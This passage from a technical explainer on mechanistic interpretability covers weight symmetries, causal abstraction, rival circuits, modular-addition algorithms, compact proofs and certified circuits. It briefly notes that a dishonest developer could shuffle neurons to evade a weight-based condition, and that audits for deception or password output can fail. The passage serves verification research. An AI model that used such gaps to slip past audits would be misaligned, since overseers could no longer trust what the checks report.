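so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. With $c = 2$, the top neuron's numbers become 4, −6, 2 and 2.5. On the input (2, 0) its activation rises from 5 to 10, but its contribution to the output is still 25. With real numbers, there are infinitely many such rescalings. On a computer, powers of two are the safest choice because they normally cause no new rounding. (Reordering a layer of three or more neurons can also change the rounding slightly, if it changes the order of the additions.)

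Here is how three true statements about the nine-weight network fare under these changes.

| Statement | After swapping the neurons | After rescaling the top neuron by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The top neuron has a positive bias | false | true |
| No incoming weight is above 3 | true | false |
| Incoming weight from $x_1$ times outgoing weight, added over both neurons, is 10.5 | true | true |

The number in the last row is the rate at which the output rises with $x_1$ when both neurons are on, so it describes the function as well as the weights. An exact correlate of a behavioural property must be unaffected by swapping or rescaling neurons, because neither changes whether the network has the property. "Neuron 5 has a large weight" therefore can't be an exact correlate across a whole architecture. But being unaffected by both changes isn't enough, because a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0 can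 have any incoming weights without altering the output, and swapping and rescaling can't turn each of those settings into all the others.

A condition that names neuron 5 can still work for a model and its descendants, because further training starts from the existing weights and usually leaves each neuron in its place. The condition does not carry over to a model trained from a different random start. A dishonest developer could also evade it by shuffling the neurons, which would not affect the model's performance.

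### Circuits and causal abstraction

Even when the weights are fixed, researchers can disagree about what the network is doing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a circuit, a selection of neurons and connections that includes at least one path from an input to an output. Researchers test a circuit by running it without the rest of the network. Its error is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. The "what" is an algorithm and a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables.

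Causal abstraction provides a test for the "what". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a small ReLU network, of which this is a simplified version. It takes four bits and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. Its first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

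$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

and the rest computes

$$y = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) + \max(0,\ h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$

where $y = 0$ means yes. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ whether the second pair does, and the answer is yes if they agree. The mapping reads $B_1$ as "match" when $h_1 = h_2$, and reads $B_2$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way.

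Many algorithms would give the same answers as the network, so matching answers are not enough to show that the network uses a particular one. The test is to interfere with both and see whether they still agree.

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $y = 1$ and the answer is no.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and note that $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with these values. Now $y = 0$ and the answer is yes.
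4. Do the same to the algorithm by running it on 1, 1, 0, 1 with $B_1$ changed to "no match". Neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer is yes again.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In this network, the two inputs for a swap of $B_1$ can be chosen in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, and the network and the algorithm give the same output for all of them.

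Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two neurons store two bits in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The bits (1, 0) become activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and (0, 1) become 0.34 and 0.94. Each neuron mixes the two bits, and rotating the coordinates back recovers both. Researchers therefore usually apply an alignment map to the activations before they look for variables, and apply its inverse after each swap. The result then depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be.

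### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be anything, the test rules out almost nothing. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the two agree under every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as finite texts can.
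- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

In the proof, the agreement between the network and the algorithm comes mostly from the map rather than from how the network works. A real number has unlimited digits, so a map can encode the whole input in every coordinate of a layer, and any variable can be worked out from any one of them. An interchange intervention then combines coordinates from different inputs, usually in a way that no input would produce. The map can translate each such combination back into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.

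This construction is limited on a computer because a 16-bit activation has only 65,536 possible values, too few to record which of 10<sup>47</sup> prompts the network received. The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone could learn the map from a reasonable number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using small reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

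Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy, although their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. For the two smallest models, the match was less accurate after training than before it. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training tested, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps, which can rotate the activations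 but not bend them, came close to perfect accuracy only once that model was fully trained.

Another experiment is more worrying, because the right answer was known. The task was to compare three pairs of objects and say yes if the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm, And-Or, checks the middle pair, checks whether either outer pair matches, and combines the results with "and". Another, And-Or-And, checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then combines the results with "or". The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained two small networks, one for each algorithm, to store that algorithm's intermediate results in the second layer. They then tested both networks for both algorithms.

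| Network trained to use | Type of map | Accuracy for And-Or-And | Accuracy for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | none or linear | perfect | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | non-linear | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| And-Or | none or linear | about 65% | perfect |
| And-Or | non-linear | perfect | perfect |

Simple maps showed which of two algorithms each network had been trained to use, but powerful maps did not. In a similar task, however, even non-linear maps stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy for an artificial algorithm that only copied the first object before computing the answer. A map trained on just 1,000 examples could fit those examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the maps were too small to learn the general pattern.

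### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations without using powerful maps. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check all or most of the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two input bits. In it, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Working in the other direction, they started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

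They then varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates, since the search left out the densest circuits.

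The number of explanations for a network fell as the number of logic gates it had to compute at once rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This is a reason to hope that large models, which have many tasks to perform, are less ambiguous than their size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

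Many of the rivals in these totals barely disagree. In one XOR circuit, the output neuron can be read as either "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are the readings of the two neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when A and B are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs under one valid reading of those neurons. Other rivals differ only in which of two neurons that do the same job they assign a gate to. The choice between And-Or and And-Or-And is a more serious disagreement because it concerns what the network computes on the way to its answer.

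### Larger language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, and even finding the smallest one can be intractable. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have multiple circuits that overlap little and are all faithful to the model's behaviour. The reason is mostly arithmetic. For example, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to select from twenty contributions to an output. If each contribution is between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 20, so at least two totals must be within 0.00002 of each other. If the model's answer leads the alternatives by more than that, both selections give the same answer.

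*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also non-unique in practice, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) checks this more thoroughly on a smaller scale, testing every subset of each group of neurons that seemed to explain how language models answered questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from another input.

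The result also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in five models, circuits made of large components vary little between examples of a task, but they also vary little between tasks, because they consist largely of the same blocks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. A researcher who wants a circuit that is both stable and specific to one behaviour may not find one at either level.

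### Restrict, generalise or accept

The most common way to reduce the number of explanations is to allow only linear maps. A network's next layer begins by multiplying and adding, so it can easily use information that is stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that, as of 2025, nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers had found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the linear maps not lengthen any vector, which stops researchers from amplifying a faint trace in the activations and counting it as a representation.

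These restrictions are useful but lack a firm justification. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps but say they can't make the argument formal. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned some of the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match between network and algorithm doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented.

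Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalisation. They compare the theorem to the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, who argued that almost any physical object counts as running almost any program if the standards are loose enough. They think causal abstraction still has value despite the new theorem, because a map that works also shows how to control the network. But people usually want an explanation to predict what will happen in untried cases. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike in the sense above, and does so by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that fits only the original pictures doesn't account for this ability.

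One of the Pythia experiments supports this. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another. No map worked for the untrained model, but the fully trained model still reached 100 per cent with non-linear maps and a fairly high score with linear ones. Testing on new names therefore showed that the matches with random networks were spurious. Testing on new examples of the same kind would not have shown this, because the scores for And-Or and And-Or-And already came from examples that the maps had not seen.

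Requiring an explanation to hold across variants of a task can also be too strict. A model can use different mechanisms for inputs that people regard as one task, and then a correct explanation of one variant should fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) covers 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. Some of the failures may have occurred because the circuits were poor explanations.

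The remaining option is to accept several explanations if they predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results. Accepting several explanations seems right for rivals like "not A" and "B and not A", as long as nobody interferes with the network. It is less satisfactory for anyone who plans to change the weights, because explanations that give the same predictions for the current network can give different predictions after an edit.

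### Verification with several explanations

A proof about a network's outputs is valid even if the explanation it relies on is not unique. If an auditor proves that a network never outputs a password on any input in some range, a different proof of the same fact doesn't invalidate the first. Two circuits that both match the network on every input in that range also match each other there, so the auditor can use whichever is easier to analyse.

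The risk is greater when a circuit has been compared with the network only on a sample of prompts. Two circuits can both match the network on 10,000 prompts even though only one of them can ever produce the password, and an auditor who finds the harmless one first might stop looking. This mistake is more likely when many circuits match, but the underlying fault is the incomplete check.

Claims that a network lacks a behaviour can also be wrong. A developer might find a circuit that makes a model flatter users, remove it and conclude that the model no longer flatters them. If the circuit was sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, another part of the network may still produce it.

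The problem is most serious for properties that are not purely behavioural. Suppose a regulator defines deception as asserting something while internally representing it as false, and an auditor checks for a variable that plays this role. With a powerful enough map, the auditor might find such a variable in a network that doesn't have one, much as Sutter and colleagues found a name-tracking algorithm in models with random weights. The verdict would then depend on which maps the auditor allows, so the regulator would have to specify the permitted maps in the definition.

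## Small networks whose behaviour has been derived from their weights

Researchers have worked out in detail how particular small networks get their answers, despite the existence of rival explanations. Most of this work is on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock with 12 hours. The task has few enough inputs that a researcher can run the network on all of them and check any explanation against the complete results.

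### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right as well.

Each input number has its own list of 128 weights, called its embedding. Read in order from 0 to 112, these weights rise and fall in waves. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves of different frequencies, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant extent. The later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency $k$, the embedding in effect places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network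 then adds by rotating:

1. For each of the five frequencies, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention layer and the ReLU neurons combine these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle:
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
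3. For every possible answer $c$, which has the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights turn these into the cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$:
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$
4. The output weights also add up the results for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 50 + 100 is 150, or 37 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies 700/113 turns round the circle, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another. Its cosine is 0.341 and its sine is 0.940. The number 100 lies 44/113 of a turn round, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.341 × (−0.768) − 0.940 × 0.640 = −0.86, and the sine formula gives −0.50. That point is 66/113 of a turn round, exactly where 37 lies, so 37 scores the maximum of 1.

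One frequency would not be enough to separate 37 clearly from other numbers. At frequency 14, 45 is only 1/113 of a turn from 37 and scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it is almost opposite and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals 1.4.

### Testing the Fourier explanation

The weights that lead from the neurons to the output scores form a table of 113 rows and 512 columns. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this table using only sines and cosines of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its overall magnitude. This check used only the weights and needed no inputs. The fit to the activations was looser. The predicted sines and cosines explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the signals that the output weights pick up from the neurons, and five cosine waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

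The researchers then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal greatly increased the loss, a measure of error. Removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so what the explanation leaves out seems to be mostly noise. When they blocked the ten signals that feed into the output weights (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

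The explanation also made it possible to detect progress that didn't show in the outputs. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but kept failing on other pairs for thousands more. It learned to add those rather suddenly, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, a pattern called grokking. The loss from the five frequencies alone, however, had begun to fall long before. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to follow only because they had studied the finished network.

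*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a different architecture, a recurrent network. It also confirms that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies by changing the weights.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found another that also performs modular addition. The Clock has to multiply sines by cosines, which attention makes possible by multiplying activations together. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 with attention fixed at a constant value, which removes this multiplication, and these networks also learned to add perfectly.

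These networks did modular addition using the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face of radius 1, the numbers 10 and 3, which add up to 1, are at 300 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint lies 0.26 from the centre in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, is in the same direction but 0.71 from the centre. For 9 and 4, it is 0.26 from the centre in the opposite direction. All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each other total has its own line, so the lines cut the disc like a pizza. A network needs only absolute values to find the right line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

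The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though their totals differ. This weakness shows up in the scores that the two algorithms give to each answer:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network answered only 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

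The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answer to all 3,481 pairs. This example of multiple realisability arose unintentionally from ordinary training with one setting changed. As the researchers gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, with some apparent hybrids in between.

Many networks fitted neither description, because both algorithms need circular embeddings. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had them, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues' strict cut-off for circularity may explain some of the difference.

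### One algorithm or two

A more abstract description may cover both algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method with the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one candidate is in both sets. Similarly, a neuron that follows a wave of one frequency responds to a set of candidates near the wave's crests, and the combined response across a few frequencies is clearly strongest for one candidate. Because these sets have no sharp boundaries, the method also works for primes such as 59 and 113, which have no smaller factors to divide by.

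This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$ and adds their cosines with equal weight. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a probability of 95 per cent and $\delta$ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough when $n$ = 113, and twelve are enough when $n$ = 113,000. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies closely followed this slow growth. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use about $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful.

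Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the ReLU neurons at a single frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. An architecture that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their embeddings, produced a torus, or doughnut shape, but a linear projection turns it into the disc.

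The dispute is partly about which stage of the network to examine and how much detail an account should keep. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on an earlier stage. Both groups had every weight and every possible input for these tiny networks, and they agree about the circles and the waves, but the first concluded in 2023 that there were two algorithms and the second concluded in 2025 that there was one. The broader description covers more networks but gives less detail about the weights of any one of them.

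### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a network works to prove lower limits on its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and no ReLU neurons, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

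These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and about 12 times as much as a number smaller by 2. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a figure from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this figure is never higher than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless bound. Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations.

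Knowing how the network works makes proofs between these extremes possible. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For 30, 12, 50, 20, the simpler sequences contain only the largest number (50), the last number (20) and at most one of the others. The program then considers combinations of three numbers instead of four. This takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

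Another 100 strategies saved more work by replacing parts of the calculation with estimates. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, with parts of the score bounded separately | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |
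| Combinations of two, with simplified weight tables | 2<sup>21</sup> | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the error | 2<sup>22</sup> | 0.0003% |

The drop from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent occurs because the proof takes the worst value of each part of a score separately, which loses information about how the parts vary together. For example, if one part is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and another is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, the total is always 10, but adding the two worst values guarantees only 0. Moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case avoids most of this loss.

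Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs tended to give higher guarantees for networks in which this explanation was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such proofs can therefore test an explanation, however it was found.

The method is most impressive on longer sequences, where there are too many inputs to test them all. With 20 numbers there are about 10<sup>36</sup> sequences, and running the network on all of them would take 2<sup>148</sup> operations, about 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof based on combinations of three numbers, which works from the weights, finished in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent on average.

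But it verifies only average accuracy. For sequences of length four, a guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network could output anything. Showing that a network never reveals a password would require a guarantee of 100 per cent, which none of the shorter proofs provides.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the unexplained part of a network. In the Max-of-4 networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. One simple pattern describes the combined table with only a small error. But a proof that simplifies each table before multiplying must allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. That allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees practically nothing.

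A simple sum illustrates the problem. If 1,000 leftover terms are each +1 or −1 and the signs are effectively random, the total typically has a magnitude of about 32. A proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for a magnitude of 1,000. A proof could compute the actual total, but then it would be no shorter. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network fail to build up. They suggest settling for estimates that hold in typical cases, the approach taken by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work.

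### Reordering objects

Modular addition is the simplest example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The reorderings of five objects form another group, in which the result depends on which reordering comes first. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the work of Nanda and colleagues to explain networks that learn such groups. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and reported a different mechanism.

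*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both explanations missed much of the internal structure, and it proposes one that combines them. It tests the new explanation with compact proofs, which gave useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. A proof can fail just because it is too crude, but many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to work in the proposed way. The earlier researchers had no comparably strict test to show them that their accounts were incomplete.

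### Circuits certified over a region

Gross and colleagues needed a new mathematical argument for their architecture, whereas Hadad and colleagues used an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, to certify circuits in small vision networks.

They start from the fact that a circuit can match a network on a sampled input and fail on a nearby one. In the nine-weight network from earlier, the top neuron computes 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 on the input (1, 1), so a circuit without that neuron gives the same output as the whole network. On (1.1, 1), the neuron computes 0.2, and its outgoing weight of 5 makes the two outputs differ by 1.

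To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier then tries to prove that the two sets of output scores stay within a chosen tolerance of each other for every input in a region around some images. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the proof still succeeds without it.

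The researchers compared this with the usual method, which drops a component if the outputs still match on sampled images. They produced 100 circuits per dataset with each method. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other datasets.

| Images | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
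|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views for steering a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region, by construction. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found by the usual sampling method, so when that method failed, it had generally left out a few components. However, the sampling method took less than a third of a second per circuit.

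A circuit's behaviour also depends on what replaces the components outside it. Researchers often set the activations of those components to zero or to an average. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits against every value those activations could take over a region of inputs, which took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found using zeros or averages passed the same test.

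Certification can also strengthen the guarantee about a circuit's size. A search that removes one component at a time does not normally reach the stronger two of the four kinds of minimal circuit described earlier. But if the certificate covers a range of inputs and at least as wide a range of replacement values, and a further technical condition holds, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The same search is then sure to end at a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without losing faithfulness. To look for the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues collect small groups of components such that any faithful circuit must include at least one member of each group, which sets a minimum size. In some runs the simple search had already reached that minimum, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

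These certificates cover only the regions around chosen images, and a certified circuit can be just as hard to understand as any other.

### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC offers it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand language models completely. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

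The smallest of these that ARC analyses reads two numbers and has ten weights, with two neurons whose activations carry over from one step to the next. ARC's analysis suggested an ideal version that anyone can check by hand. After reading a number $x$, the ideal network updates its two activations to

$$h_1' = \max(0,\ x - h_1 + h_2), \qquad h_2' = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2 - x)$$

At the end, the first position's score is $h_1 - h_2$ and the second's is $h_2 - h_1$. Since $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$, each step replaces the difference $h_1 - h_2$ with $x$ minus that difference. The difference starts at 0, becomes $x_0$ after the first number and $x_1 - x_0$ after the second. It follows that, rounding aside, for every possible input the first position has the higher score exactly when the first number is smaller. For 3 followed by 1, the difference is −2, so the second position has the higher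 score.

The trained network is a slightly imperfect copy. Its output follows one of six linear formulas, depending on the inputs. In two of the six, the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

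ARC also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact used in the explanation would have been by chance. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the factors in four of the six cases adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of about 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that went into training the network, and ARC thinks this one plausibly qualifies.

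The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as random testing does, and considers the network more or less understood.

ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It worked out what five of the network's 16 neurons do. Several of these track the largest number seen so far with one position left out, which is a sensible approach to the task. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but that network needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons do not correspond to any of them. Most of the trained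 network's other eleven neurons have many strong connections, and ARC did not deal with the errors in its approximations. It can therefore explain how a network could do this task, but not why the trained one fails on 4.7 per cent of lists. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

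The network with 432 weights is harder to explain than the modular-addition network, which has 225,000, for two reasons. First, the modular-addition network is repetitive. 433 of its 512 neurons mostly follow a wave of a single frequency, so a few formulas describe nearly all of them. Second, Nanda and colleagues used an easier test. They showed that their formulas fit the network closely, but did not have to calculate its error rate from the weights.

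### How the cost grows

The work needed for the compact proofs grows more slowly with input length than with vocabulary size. Lengthening the input from 4 numbers to 20 increased the work of checking combinations of three from 2<sup>25</sup> to 2<sup>29</sup> operations, while the work of running every sequence rose from 2<sup>47</sup> to 2<sup>148</sup>. For sequences of ten, doubling the vocabulary from 64 numbers to 128 multiplied the work by eight and lowered the guarantee from 91.4 to 88.2 per cent.

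Depth is the most serious problem. ARC explained its ten-weight network essentially by checking each linear case in turn, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, such an explanation would take far more bits than the weights contain. Errors can also build up over more layers. Gross and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing a network with one layer and no ReLU neurons, and they leave open whether their method can work on larger models.

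Existing verifiers can handle several layers, but each query is hard in the worst case, and Hadad and colleagues need at least one for every component they try to remove. They acknowledge that verifiers are still of limited use on state-of-the-art models, and their own circuits have at most a few dozen components. Nanda and colleagues worked out their explanation largely by hand, so human effort grows too. The five neurons ARC could explain in its 432-weight network had few strong connections. Some researchers now train language models to have mostly zero weights so that more of their neurons are like this.

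## Experiments that break a language model's weights into readable parts

The studies of small networks each began with a known task and looked for the algorithm behind it. A language model does thousands of things, many of which nobody has thought to look for, so researchers often divide the network into parts first and then find out what each part does. Someone who understood every entry in a complete list of parts could conclude that no part of the network does some particular thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, proposed using such a list to argue that a model will never behave in certain ways, and explained why the list is hard to make.

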